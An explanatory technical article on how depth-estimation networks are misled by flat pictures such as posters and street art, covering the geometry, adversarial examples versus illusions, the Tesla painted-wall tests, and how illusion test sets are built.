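# Optical illusions in machine depth perception: testing whether flat pictures fool depth estimators

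## How depth is estimated from images, and what a flat picture does to it

Depth estimation means computing how far each visible surface is from the camera, using one or more photographs. The result is a depth map, an image in which each pixel's value is the distance to the surface seen there. Robots, self-driving cars, augmented-reality systems and 3D reconstruction software all use depth maps. Laser scanners and other depth sensors can measure these distances directly, but they add cost and hardware, so much research focuses on estimating depth with ordinary cameras.

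A one-image (monocular) estimator is a neural network that predicts a depth map from a single photograph. A two-image (binocular, or stereo) estimator matches points between two photographs taken side by side and computes each point's depth from how far it shifts between them. Newer multi-view networks accept any number of photographs.

Flat pictures are hard for all of these methods, and hardest for those that use a single image. Examples include a pit painted on a road, a poster of a corridor, and a television showing a landscape. The surface that bears the picture, called the carrier surface, is flat or nearly flat, and it is the first physical surface along the camera's line of sight. A robot needs the distance to the asphalt, paper or glass, but it may instead get the depth of the depicted scene, such as a hole in the road or several metres of corridor behind a solid wall.

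### Why one photograph does not fix depth

A camera records the direction and colour of incoming light, but not how far the light has travelled. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z lands on the image at x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves x and y unchanged, so every point along a ray from the camera lands on the same pixel.

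If k is the same for all rays, the whole scene grows or shrinks together, as with a room and an exact doll's-house copy of it. Researchers usually mean this ambiguity when they call the one-image problem ill-posed. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scenes of different scale leading to identical images. But the projection also allows k to differ from ray to ray. Suppose a corridor begins 2 m from the camera and ends at 6 m, and the k for each ray brings its point to 2 m. The corridor then collapses onto a flat surface, and each ray keeps its colour. The result is a photograph of the corridor mounted across its mouth, with the mouth life-size and the end wall at a third of its real size. If the lighting and the printing match, the camera receives the same image from the print as from the open corridor.

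Knowing the scale of the scene is therefore not enough to determine the depth of each object in it. A ruler held against the wall gives the overall scale, but the door in the middle could still be large and far away or small and near.

*One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) points out that the architecture of current models allows only one depth value per pixel, so where a scene is ambiguous, their estimates are systematically biased toward one of the possible layers.

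### Pictorial cues, and which of them networks use

Depth can be estimated from a single image because real scenes have regularities. Parallel lines converge in the image as they recede. The texture of a surface looks finer further away. Shading indicates how a surface curves, and a near object hides parts of the things behind it. Very distant objects lose contrast and turn bluish, and objects outside the focal plane blur. These pictorial cues mostly give depth order or shape. Two others can give an actual distance, and van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, write them as formulas. If an object's true height is H and it appears h pixels tall, then Z = fH/h. If the camera stands at height Y above flat ground and the object touches the ground y pixels below the horizon, then Z = fY/y.

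Suppose a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and sits 1.5 m above the floor. A 2 m door that appears 70 pixels tall is then 20 m away. The foot of the door lies 52.5 pixels below the horizon, which also gives 20 m. If a print of the scene hangs 2 m from the camera, with the door 20 cm tall on the paper, the door still covers 70 pixels and its foot is still 52.5 pixels below the horizon. Both cues still give 20 m, although the paper is only 2 m away, because they rely on doors being 2 m tall and objects standing on the floor, and neither is true of the printed door. A competent painter reproduces the other cues too.

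Instead of these formulas, a network has a prior, learned from training images, about which appearances usually go with which depths. Researchers only partly know which cues make up that prior.

In the most direct experiment, from 2019, van Dijk and de Croon tested a network called MonoDepth on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. They cut cars out of photographs and pasted them into others as if at 1.0 to 3.0 times the original distance. When they changed both the size and the vertical position of the car, the predicted depth tracked the intended distance. It also did so when they changed position alone, though with a slight overestimate and more scatter. When they changed size alone, the predicted depth stayed the same. MonoDepth did not reliably detect a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road as obstacles, and they concluded that it needs a strong edge where an object meets the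 ground. Such a network might miss a soft-edged painting on the road but respond to a painted car with a crisp lower edge. The result may not hold for current models, since the experiment covered only one network and used images from a car-mounted camera at a fixed height. *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) found that networks of that generation often used only some of the edges in an image.

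For newer networks, the evidence is broader but less direct. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) froze 20 pretrained vision models and trained small add-on networks (probes) to solve six tasks from the models' internal features: find the horizon, match shadows to objects, decide whether an object is partly hidden, find the vanishing point, pick the larger of two objects, and order two patches of a textured plane by depth. Depth Anything V2, a widely used one-image estimator, had the best average, though no model was consistently best on all six tasks. Models that did well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well, but a successful probe shows only that the features contain information about a cue, not that the depth output depends on it.

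Danier and colleagues also found that recent models pretrained on single images were weak on texture gradient, while all three models pretrained on several views of a scene ranked in the top four. This result may matter more for flat pictures than the other five, because the grain of the surface the picture is on, such as brick under paint or the weave of a canvas, is one of the few things in a photograph that can show how the real surface is oriented. Texture gradient was also the only task that used synthetic images, which could account for part of the difference.

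*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) gives more direct evidence of which cues a model uses. It perturbed the internal features that matter most for depth in DINO, a family of image encoders that many depth estimators build on. It sorted these features into three main groups, for perspective lines, soft shadows and lighting gradients, and abrupt changes in texture detail, all of which a good picture contains.

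### What one-image estimators learn, and what their numbers mean

Early depth networks each learned from one kind of scene, and a network trained on rooms failed on streets. Pooling datasets was the obvious remedy, but the labels did not fit together. As Liu and colleagues recount, some datasets held absolute depth, some held depth of unknown scale, and some held disparity from uncalibrated camera pairs. MiDaS, an influential network, got round this with a training error that first fits the prediction to the label:

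L = min over s, t of (1/n) Σ |s·yᵢ + t − yᵢ*|

Here yᵢ is the prediction at pixel i, yᵢ* is the label and n is the number of pixels. The formula supplies the best scale s and shift t, so training does not penalise the network for getting them wrong. The output is relative depth, which is correct at best up to an unknown scale and shift, whereas metric depth is in metres.

*Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) belongs to this line of work. The team trained a large "teacher" network only on synthetic images, 595,000 of them, because a graphics engine supplies exact depth even for glass and thin mesh, where real sensors err. The teacher then labelled 62 million real photographs, and "student" networks learned from those labels. The students return relative *inverse* depth, a number q at each pixel that satisfies 1/Z = s·q + t, where s and t differ from image to image. Converting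 the map to metres requires at least two known distances. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned separate versions that return metres.

Relative depth output, though it has no units, is enough to show whether an estimator has treated a poster as flat. Dividing the equation of a plane, αX + βY + γZ + δ = 0, by Z makes it linear in x, y and 1/Z. A flat wall therefore appears in an inverse-depth map as a constant or an even ramp, whatever the values of s and t, while a corridor shows creases where its floor, walls and ceiling meet. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linearity to correct faulty depth labels.

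In the teacher-and-student scheme, the student learns whatever depth the teacher predicts for a poster in one of the 62 million photographs, right or wrong. The successor, *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), adds a partial check. It again trains a teacher on synthetic data, but aligns the teacher's maps to the real depth measurements that came with the photographs. The alignment fits one scale and one shift using RANSAC, a method that tries many small random samples and keeps the fit that matches the most points. This corrects the map as a whole, but if the teacher has predicted a corridor's depth for a small poster, the poster would probably be treated as an outlier and stay wrong.

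Other one-image models differ in what they predict and where their prior comes from. According to Liu and colleagues, MoGe learned from 9 million images to output a 3D point for each pixel, again up to scale and shift; its successor MoGe-2 adds a small branch that predicts one global scale factor. Marigold's developers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on a limited set of synthetic images to turn noise into a depth map step by step, guided by the photograph. Depth Pro predicts depth in metres, so it also has to predict the focal length, because a distant camera with a narrow field of view and a close one with a wide field of view can take nearly the same photograph. Predicting a focal length or global scale helps with the doll's-house ambiguity but not with the flat-picture ambiguity, which affects each ray separately.

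These networks do very well on ordinary scenes. On NYUv2, a standard set of indoor photographs, Liu and colleagues measured mean errors of 3.4% of the true depth for MoGe, 4.2% for Depth Pro and 5.2% for Marigold, after fitting scale and shift. Their benchmark leaves out ambiguous regions such as reflective surfaces, and these errors don't predict how the networks will behave on a poster.

### What a second photograph adds

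Put two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way, a distance B apart. A point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the left image at f·X/Z. Seen from the right camera it lies at sideways position X − B, so it appears there at f·(X − B)/Z. The difference is the disparity, the horizontal shift of the point between the two photographs in pixels:

disparity = f·B/Z = focal length × camera separation / depth

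X has dropped out, and so has every assumption about what the point belongs to. (Z is the distance measured straight ahead, so all points of a wall facing the cameras have the same disparity.)

With a focal length of 700 pixels and two cameras 63 mm apart, about the spacing of human eyes, a wall at 2 m shifts by 700 × 0.063 / 2 = 22.05 pixels between the two images. The end of a real corridor at 6 m shifts by 7.35 pixels. If a photograph of the corridor hangs on the wall, its printed far end shifts by 22.05 pixels, like everything else on the paper. The real and printed far ends are identical in a single image, but their shifts differ by 14.7 pixels. This difference shrinks with distance but is large at room scale.

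A stereo method has to find matching points before it can use the formula. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The software first rectifies the image pair so that matching points lie on the same row, then compares features along each row and stores the similarities in a table called a cost volume. A recurrent network uses this table to refine a disparity map over several rounds. Matching fails on blank walls, which have no distinctive features, and on glass and mirrors. On a mirror, the points that match belong to the reflection, so the computed depth lies behind the mirror. A matte poster with plenty of detail is easy to match.

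That argument concerns geometry, but a trained stereo network also has a prior and may not follow the formula everywhere. Yao and colleagues report that various illusions mislead one-image, two-image and multi-view estimators.

### Multi-view transformers

Classical reconstruction from many photographs detects distinctive points, matches them, solves for the camera positions, and then computes dense depth. DUSt3R replaced these stages with one transformer, a network that lets every part of its input exchange information with every other. It directly predicts a 3D point for each pixel in two photographs, and the relative position of the cameras follows from those points. VGGT extended the approach to more views and trained one network on several outputs at once, including depth. Depth Anything 3 reduces the outputs to two maps per photograph, one of depth and one of camera rays. The first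 two thirds of its network's layers process each image separately, and the last third alternate between doing that and processing all the images together. Lin and colleagues note that it becomes a one-image estimator when given one photograph. None of these models has the disparity formula built in. They can learn to use parallax, the shift of points between viewpoints, but their design doesn't ensure that parallax outweighs pictorial cues when the two disagree.

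| Estimator | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | one photograph | relative inverse depth; metres in separate fine-tuned versions |
| Marigold | one photograph | relative depth |
| MoGe | one photograph | a 3D point per pixel, up to scale and shift |
| Depth Pro | one photograph | depth in metres, with a predicted focal length |
| Stereo methods | a rectified pair | disparity in pixels; metres if focal length and separation are known |
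| DUSt3R | two photographs, camera positions unknown | a 3D point per pixel |
| Depth Anything 3 | any number of photographs, camera positions optional | a depth map and a ray map per photograph |

### Why pictures seldom deceive people for long

Human vision relies on similar guesswork. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes human depth illusions to rules of thumb about perspective, shading, occlusion and relative size, much the same list as for networks. But a person standing in front of a poster has more information. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) lists, among other human depth cues, binocular disparity, convergence (the inward turn of the eyes), accommodation (the focusing of the lens) and the relative motion of near and far things as the observer moves. All four respond to the poster's flat surface, not the depths in the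 picture. With eyes 63 mm apart, the lines of sight to a point at 2 m meet at about 1.8 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees for a point at 6 m. A person with one eye closed can get the same comparison by moving their head 63 mm sideways. A frame, the surrounding wall, glare or brushstrokes also show that the thing is a picture.

These cues do not always determine what people see. In the hollow-face illusion, people see the inside of a mask as a normal, outward-facing face, even though both eyes supply correct disparity. *Perception Is All You Need* (Kadem, 2026) reviews research on the illusion and cites a rate of about 99% among healthy observers. Viewing the mask with both eyes from close up, or moving at short range, should weaken the illusion, and Kadem recommends keeping viewers more than half a metre away to preserve it. Faces seem to be a special case, because a lifetime of seeing outward-facing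 ones creates an unusually strong expectation.

A person loses most of these advantages when looking at a photograph *of* the poster, because two eyes and a moving head then reveal only the distance to the print or screen, not how far the poster was from the camera. If the photograph also shows the frame and the surrounding wall, a person can still work out that the corridor is a picture, and an estimator could in principle do the same. If the photograph is cropped to the printed corridor and shows no grain or glare, neither has any evidence that the corridor is a picture.

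## How an illusion differs from an attack

An adversarial example is an input that a person or program has optimised against a model, adjusting it until the output goes wrong. An ordinary poster can also fool a depth estimator, though nobody designed it to. Anyone testing an estimator needs to treat the two separately, because an estimator with good defences against adversarial examples can still be as easy to fool with a poster as it was without them.

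### How attackers build adversarial examples

The usual recipe starts with an estimator f and an ordinary photograph x whose true depth map is Z. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the error as large as possible while altering no pixel by more than a small amount ε:

maximise over δ: error(f(x + δ), Z), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the error. They change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, cut back any change larger than a limit, ε, and repeat. Researchers often set ε to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, about 3% of a pixel's range, which most people would not notice. An attacker without the weights can estimate the same directions by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the outputs.

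*Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard result for image classifiers, in which the network labels two pictures as different objects even though they look identical to a person. A survey of human and machine illusions by Yang and colleagues shows the same kind of error in a captioning model, which described two bears as "two sheep in a field" after pixel changes too small to see.

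Attackers can also limit the area they change instead of how much each pixel changes. They optimise a patch, print it, and stick it on a real object. People can see the patch, but it usually just looks oddly coloured to them and doesn't mislead them about distance.

An attack queries the depth estimator f at every step of its search. A pavement artist also searches, walking back to the intended viewpoint and correcting the lines until a painted pit looks deep, but judges the result by eye. The designer of a holiday advertisement isn't trying to deceive anyone about depth.

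### Three questions for classifying a misleading input

1. Did anyone optimise the input against a model?
2. Does it also mislead people?
3. Does it still work when another model replaces the first?

A tester can't tell from a picture's appearance whether it was optimised against a depth estimator, so they have to find out who made it and how. Someone who hangs a painted road across a real one to crash a car is attacking the car, but the painting isn't an adversarial example if they never checked it against the car's software. Less obviously, selecting pictures can also be a form of optimisation. If a tester photographs 1,000 posters and keeps the 50 on which one estimator does worst, they have searched against that estimator without altering a pixel, and its score on those 50 will look unfairly bad compared with other models' scores.

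Almost everyone sees depth in a photograph of a corridor, but almost nobody mistakes it for a real corridor. For depth estimation, it is useful to count people as misled only if they misjudge where the first physical surface is. The tester should show them exactly the crop that the estimator received and ask where a stick pushed along the line of sight would stop. Yao and colleagues deleted frames from their collection of illusions if people could not perceive the illusion. That keeps out arbitrary model errors, but it also means the collection can't be used to measure how often a picture fools networks but not people.

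Testing whether the effect persists across models requires models that differ in more than name, because two that share an image encoder or teacher network may fail for the same reason. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) covers a fair variety of designs and reports that six single-image networks, some of them built on image generators, all predict relief in flat pictures. An effect that persists across models isn't necessarily an illusion, because some optimised perturbations also transfer between networks. But if a picture fools only one network, the cause is probably a defect in that network.

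The first question is whether the input was optimised to fool the model. If it was, it is an adversarial example, regardless of the other answers. If it was not, testing people shows whether they share the illusion or only the machine makes the error, and testing other models shows whether to repair one network or suspect the whole approach.

| Input | Optimised against a model? | Do people misjudge the surface? | After a change of model | Classification |
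|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel changes to a photograph | yes | no | effect may vanish | adversarial example |
| Printed patch from an optimiser | yes | seldom | effect may vanish | adversarial example |
| Pit painted on a pavement, seen from the intended spot | no | often | effect tends to persist | illusion shared with people |
| Corridor poster with its frame in view | no | seldom | needs testing | illusion for the machine only |
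| The same poster cropped to the print, with no grain or glare | no | yes | effect should persist | ambiguous input |

In the last row, no estimator could do better than guess.

### Why defences against small perturbations miss a poster

The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training photograph, the developer computes the most harmful δ within the cap and trains the network to give the correct depth with δ added. The network learns to keep its depth estimates stable when pixel values change by up to ε.

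Hanging a poster of a corridor on a white wall changes many pixels by far more than 3%, so the photograph with the poster lies well outside the region that the training protected. The network may also keep returning a corridor when any pixel in that photograph changes slightly. A mathematical guarantee that the output cannot change much within ε would hold for this wrong answer as well as for a right one.

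Other defences blur, compress or denoise the image before the network receives it. This can destroy a finely tuned pixel pattern, but it leaves the pictorial cues that make the poster look deep almost intact. It may even do harm, because it can smooth away the grain of the real surface.

Attacks and illusions require a depth estimator to treat small image differences in opposite ways. A photograph and its perturbed copy show the same scene, so they should get the same depth map. But a corridor and a good print of it need different depth maps, even though they can produce nearly the same photograph. Training a network to ignore tiny differences could make it worse at using the ones that distinguish a print from a real scene. This is only a prediction, but it is easy to check by scoring the same estimator on posters before and after adversarial training.

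In a control experiment, Nguyen and colleagues scored how sharply a predicted surface bends inside a region that is really flat or gently curved. Illusions scored about 861, roughly sixteen times the score of about 54 for edited versions without the illusion. Adding mild random noise to the edited versions raised their score to 65 at most, a far smaller effect than the illusion's. But random noise is much weaker than the optimised noise an attacker would use, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the network would withstand an attack.

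### Learned priors or rare inputs

Nguyen and colleagues describe flat-picture errors as cases where learned priors override geometric reality. If that is right, posters expose a general weakness in how depth networks weigh their input. The obvious objection is that pavement paintings are rare, networks do badly on all sorts of rare inputs, and more examples would fix the problem. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that one can view such content as outside the training distribution.

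A little probability helps here, because a prior can fill a gap in the evidence or override evidence that is present, and only the second is a fault. Compare two explanations of a photograph, a print and a real corridor:

odds of a print, given the image = (how much better a print explains the image) × (odds of a print beforehand)

Suppose that one in 200 corridor-like views is a print, so the prior odds of a print are 1 to 199. If the photograph is a tight crop with no grain or glare, a print and a real corridor explain it equally well, and the odds stay the same. "Corridor" is then the sensible answer, even when it is wrong. Now suppose the photograph includes a frame and some wall around it, and that such a border is 1,000 times as likely with a print as with a real corridor. The odds become 1,000 to 199, or about 5 to 1 in favour of a print, so an estimator that still returns a corridor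 is giving its prior too much weight.

Some of the evidence for the "override" account comes from cases where the network lacked information. Nguyen and colleagues' opening example is a painted section of road. Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat surface when given the whole street, but predicted obstacles when given only the painted section. Without the surroundings, it fell back on its prior. That is dangerous for a car with a narrow or blocked view, but it doesn't show that the network overrides evidence it has. Better support comes from DUSt3R and VGGT, multi-view networks that can compare photographs. Yao and colleagues conclude from their tests that both still rely heavily on pictorial cues in scenes with illusions, even though the shift between the photographs contradicts those cues.

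The reply that illusions are rare inputs is strongest for street art. Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 scenes, about 80% of them outdoors and 40% on pedestrian walkways, and most show art designed to create an illusion of depth. Only about 37 scenes, or 8%, resemble billboards or advertisements. A robot designer can therefore learn little from a high failure rate on this set about how often ordinary office posters will cause trouble.

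The reply is weaker for posters and screens, which are common. The 62 million photographs used to train Depth Anything V2 must include many of them, so posters and screens are hardly outside the training data. Adding more would not help if the teacher network mislabelled those as well.

The shape of the errors also counts against unfamiliarity as the whole explanation. An unfamiliar image could produce any sort of wrong depth map, but the errors on flat pictures typically follow the depicted scene. A tester could separate the two explanations by printing the corridor twice, once intact and once cut into tiles and shuffled. Both prints are unusual, so if the estimator predicts a flat surface for the shuffled print and a deep scene for the intact one, the error comes from the perspective rather than the novelty. On present evidence the errors look systematic, and training has probably not removed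 them because such pictures are rare.

### Illusions in other image networks

In 2019 Gomez-Villa and colleagues used simpler illusions to test whether training on natural images is enough to produce human-like errors. They trained six small networks to remove noise, blur or both from photographs, then gave them classic brightness illusions such as White's illusion, in which identical grey bars look lighter or darker depending on the stripes around them. Although the networks had no training on illusions or human judgements, the simpler ones shifted brightness in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases, by the team's count.

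The team took this as a sign that such illusions arise in any system that learns basic visual tasks from natural scenes. But in their own tests, a 17-layer denoising network from another group, which had learned the same sort of task, failed to reproduce three of the five greyscale illusions and showed only very small shifts in the other two. Learning from natural images therefore does not guarantee that a network will make the same errors as people.

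Other researchers have deliberately trained networks to show illusions. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2021 study by Kubota and colleagues fitted networks to people's judgements of illusions, and some of the networks showed stronger illusions than people do. This shows that a network can learn to reproduce the error, but not that the error would arise without such training.

Matching errors can also have different causes. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolbox for checking this, which covers 30 findings from psychology, including several size illusions. One is the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal horizontal lines cross a pair of converging lines and the upper one looks longer. Many psychologists link it to the way people infer depth, so it is closely related to the printed corridor. For the size illusions, the toolbox includes scrambled versions with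 the same parts in disorder. A researcher trains a small add-on network to read off a size from the scrambled images, then applies it to the intact illusion. If the reading shifts, the arrangement of the parts caused the shift. Biscione and colleagues say some earlier studies reported human-like illusions in networks, while others reported mixed or conflicting results.

### Vision-language models that report absent illusions

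Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can make a different mistake by reporting an illusion in a picture that only resembles a famous one. In one example from the survey by Yang and colleagues, two arcs are arranged like a well-known size illusion, but the lower arc really is longer. A person sees the difference, but GPT-4o and a Qwen model treated it as an illusion.

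The survey cites a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL-7B misclassified around 50% of such pictures, while earlier models had failed on nearly all of them. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and the figure may not hold for their successors. In Tomer Ullman's 2024 experiments, errors rose sharply when the question began with a phrase such as "In this illusion", even though the image contained no illusion.

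These pictures fool several models but not people, and nobody optimised them against a model, so by the three questions they are neither attacks nor illusions in the human sense. As with the corridor poster, a familiar pattern outweighs what is in the image. But the vision-language models also learn from text, so captions that pair certain drawings with the word "illusion" could explain the mistake without any failure of vision.

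For depth estimation, the practical risk is the opposite error. If a robot uses such a model to check whether a hole in the road is real or painted, the model might misclassify a real hole as painted. A fair test therefore needs real holes as well as pictures of holes, and a question that doesn't suggest the answer.

### From wrong depth to wrong objects

An error in a depth map does harm only if something acts on it. Yao and colleagues give a first indication of such harm by running YOLO3D, a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects, on photographs from their own recordings. They publish the resulting pictures and conclude that illusions can seriously affect detection.

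The pictures show that an illusion can lead a detector to draw wrong boxes. They come without error rates, so readers can't tell how many boxes were false, misplaced or missing. They also don't show that wrong depth caused the wrong boxes, since a detector may draw a box around a painted car simply because it looks like a car. To find out, a tester would need to count the false boxes inside the illusion region, compare them with those on the same surface without the picture, and record the depth estimate at each one.

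### A car driven at a painted wall

The best-known driving case has the same gap. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published a video in which a Tesla Model Y drove at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla relied on cameras, and for comparison Rober used a Lexus with lidar, a sensor that times the return of laser pulses. Paint on the wall doesn't change how long a pulse takes to return, which is about 133 billionths of a second from 20 m away.

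Rober said the Tesla was on Autopilot at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. It went through the wall and crushed a child-like mannequin on the other side. The Lexus stopped before the wall, according to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*.

Critics disputed several parts of the set-up. The car-news site InsideEVs updated its story to list three doubts: Autopilot seemed to be off during parts of the test, Rober had used several takes, and Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, had promoted the video. Futurism reported that another YouTuber, Kevin Paffrath, alleged that Luminar had paid Rober and that Rober had switched Autopilot off just before the crash. Others said he should have used Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system. The OECD's incident monitor also lists the test, as *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025),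 but its summary is machine-written and does not independently verify the test.

Rober answered with 18 seconds of raw footage. According to The Express Tribune, he said that the system disengaged 17 frames before impact, that he didn't know why, and that his feet were not touching the pedals.

That detail matters less than the argument over it suggests. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers 17.9 m each second. Seventeen frames last 0.28 to 0.71 seconds at common frame rates (60 to 24 frames per second), so the car was 5 to 13 m from the wall 17 frames before impact. Braking hard on dry asphalt, at about 8 m/s², a car needs 20 m to stop from that speed. If Autopilot was on until then, it had already failed to brake in time. If it was off earlier, the run isn't evidence about Autopilot. Only the car's logs could show which happened.

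Later the same month another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD. He used a Model Y with Tesla's older computer and FSD 12.5.4.2, and a Cybertruck with the newer computer and FSD 13.2.8, according to the car-trade outlet CBT News. InsideEVs reported that the Model Y failed on every attempt and the driver had to brake. The Cybertruck stopped by itself, according to Hagerty.

The newer system did better, but the vehicle, cameras, computer and software all differed between the two tests. The enthusiast site Not a Tesla App, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video Puts Tesla's FSD V13*, suggested that sharper cameras and full-resolution processing might explain the result, but said this was not entirely clear. This is plausible, since a sharper image could show brushwork, panel joints or the edge of the wall. Paul's wall also had a truck behind it for support, whereas Rober's stood free,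 and the system might have detected part of the truck.

Going by the published accounts, Rober's painted wall is not an adversarial example. He meant to fool the car, but none of the accounts describes anyone adjusting the painting against Tesla's software. It is uncertain whether the wall would mislead people, because Paul knew about it when he braked. A fair test would need drivers who did not know. The effect appeared in two Model Ys running different software but not in the Cybertruck, so it persisted through one change of system but not another.

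None of this shows what depth the cars computed. The Model Y may have been fooled by the flat picture and placed open road where the wall stood. Or it may have estimated the wall's distance correctly but not acted on it, because the software recognised no vehicle or person there or had too little confidence in the estimate to justify hard braking. The Cybertruck may have stopped in response to the wall's edge or shadow while still getting the depth of the painted road wrong. According to TechEBlog's post *Kyle Paul Tesla Cybertruck FSD Mark Rober Fake Wall*, the Model Y's dashboard screen barely showed the wall until the car was within a few feet, but that screen is a simplified drawing for the driver, not a depth map.

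A repeat of the test could show whether the painted road caused the car to hit the wall if it recorded the depth estimates, the state of the driving system and the brake commands with synchronized timestamps, and included runs at the same wall painted plain grey. If the car hits the grey wall too, the painted road was not the cause.

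## Collecting illusions and establishing their true depth

A test set for measuring whether flat pictures fool depth estimators needs photographs of such pictures, an outline of the illusion region in each photograph, and the true depth of the surface the picture is on. Photographs of posters and street art are plentiful, but the true depth is usually unknown because nobody recorded the camera's distance from the wall or pavement.

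Three published sets of illusions handle true depth differently. Bartolomei and colleagues staged 26 indoor scenes, called MonoTrap, and measured their depth with a lidar. Yao and colleagues built a much larger set, 3D-Visual-Illusion, from web videos, computer-generated videos and their own recordings. They computed depth for the videos and measured it for the recordings. Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs for 3D-Mirage, which has no measured depth.

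| Set | Size | What the images show | Source of the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoTrap | 26 scenes | staged patterns in indoor scenes | lidar |
| 3D-Visual-Illusion, web videos | 176,530 frames from 1,384 videos | paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, screens, holograms | a network's prediction, corrected with a fitted plane |
| 3D-Visual-Illusion, generated videos | 2,382 frames from 234 videos | mirrors | a 3D reconstruction, corrected with a fitted plane |
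| 3D-Visual-Illusion, real test set | 617 frames in 72 scenes | paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, screens | lidar |
| 3D-Mirage | 468 photographs, 1,872 pairs | street art and advertisements | none |

### Staging scenes or searching the web

MonoTrap's 26 scenes contain flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like a transparent surface with something behind it. Bartolomei and colleagues recorded them with a calibrated stereo camera, so the same scenes can test one-image and two-image estimators. Staging a scene lets a tester control distance and lighting, and photograph the same wall before and after hanging the pattern. But staging is slow, and 26 scenes give only a rough failure rate. If an estimator fails on 13 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%.

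Bartolomei and colleagues designed their patterns to challenge single-image depth estimators. Anyone staging a new set should choose the patterns before running any network on them, or also publish the discarded ones, to avoid selecting patterns because they fool one particular network.

Searching the web gives far more variety. Yao and colleagues used keywords to find 5,226 videos with over 52 million frames, then filtered them in three rounds. First, a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the images. Half concerned content, such as whether the image contained optical-illusion graffiti or a screen showing 3D objects, and half concerned quality, such as blur, captions and hands covering the artwork. This left 4,519 videos with 1.4 million frames. People then removed blurry or obstructed frames, which left 1,384 videos with 236,000 frames. While outlining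 the illusions, annotators also deleted repetitive frames and frames in which people could not perceive the illusion. The final 176,530 frames are about one in 300 of those downloaded.

The annotators filtered out the weakest illusions. The vision-language model may have filtered out some of the strongest, because a model that mistakes a painted hole for a real one would not report flat artwork. Nobody has measured how often that happened, but a tester could estimate it by inspecting a few hundred of the rejected frames.

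The number of frames also overstates the variety. Each surviving video supplies 128 frames on average, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The same problem affects the real test set, which has 617 frames but only 72 scenes. If an estimator tends to succeed or fail on all frames of a scene together, a failure rate near 50% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 4 points if the 617 images were independent.

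The photographs in 3D-Mirage include chalk drawings that look three-dimensional only from one spot, murals with forced perspective, and large advertisements. Photographers usually stand where a chalk drawing's illusion is strongest, but a delivery robot can approach from any direction and mostly sees a stretched pattern. Failure rates on photographs of chalk drawings therefore measure performance from near the worst viewpoint.

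### Outlining the illusion region

A person standing on a painted pit has real depth, so if the outline of the illusion includes that person, an estimator that correctly predicts their shape gets a worse score. About 40% of the scenes in 3D-Mirage contain real people or objects on or near the illusion. Nguyen and colleagues drew the outlines by hand as polygons and nested further polygons inside them to cut out the real objects.

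They also drew a separate polygon for each surface that an illusion covers. About 16% of their scenes have a painting that runs across several surfaces, for example from the pavement up a wall. A single outline would suggest that the whole painting lies on one plane, so an estimator that correctly found the corner between pavement and wall would seem wrong.

Yao and colleagues outlined the illusions in their frames with SAM2, a network that turns mouse clicks on an object into a precise mask. Its automatic mode had trouble finding the illusions, so people clicked on them in every frame. They also marked an area of the real surface next to the picture, which the team needed to compute depth. Yao and colleagues describe this manual work as slow and laborious, and list it among their method's limitations.

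Nguyen and colleagues then cut four random crops from each photograph to imitate a camera with a narrow or partly blocked view. Each crop is centred on the illusion, which fills at least 40% of it. Pairing each crop with its full photograph gives 4 × 468 = 1,872 pairs. The illusions cover 49% of the full photographs on average, while the crops cover only 41%, so a typical crop is too small to hold an average-sized illusion. Many crops must show little besides the painting. As with the cropped painted road, an error on one of these may only show that the crop contained too little evidence for the estimator.

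Crops of one photograph are even more alike than neighbouring video frames. Nguyen and colleagues therefore kept all crops of a photograph together when they split the set into 421 training scenes and 47 test scenes. If they had split the 1,872 pairs at random, a network could have been trained on one crop of a mural and tested on another. The equivalent precaution for a set built from videos is to split it by video.

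### Computing depth without a sensor

Yao and colleagues had no depth measurements for their web videos, so they ran Depth Anything V2, the one-image estimator, on every frame and treated its relative inverse depth as disparity for an unknown camera. They reported that the result was completely wrong inside the illusions. They replaced the prediction there, assuming that the picture lies on the same plane as the real surface next to it, and kept the prediction elsewhere.

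The procedure for one frame is as follows:

1. Predict a disparity for every pixel.
2. Mark the illusion region and a neighbouring support region, such as the bare asphalt around a painted pit.
3. Fit a plane to the predicted disparities in the support region.
4. Replace the disparities in the illusion region with the values of that plane.
5. Smooth the result, so that the support region has clean edges against its surroundings.

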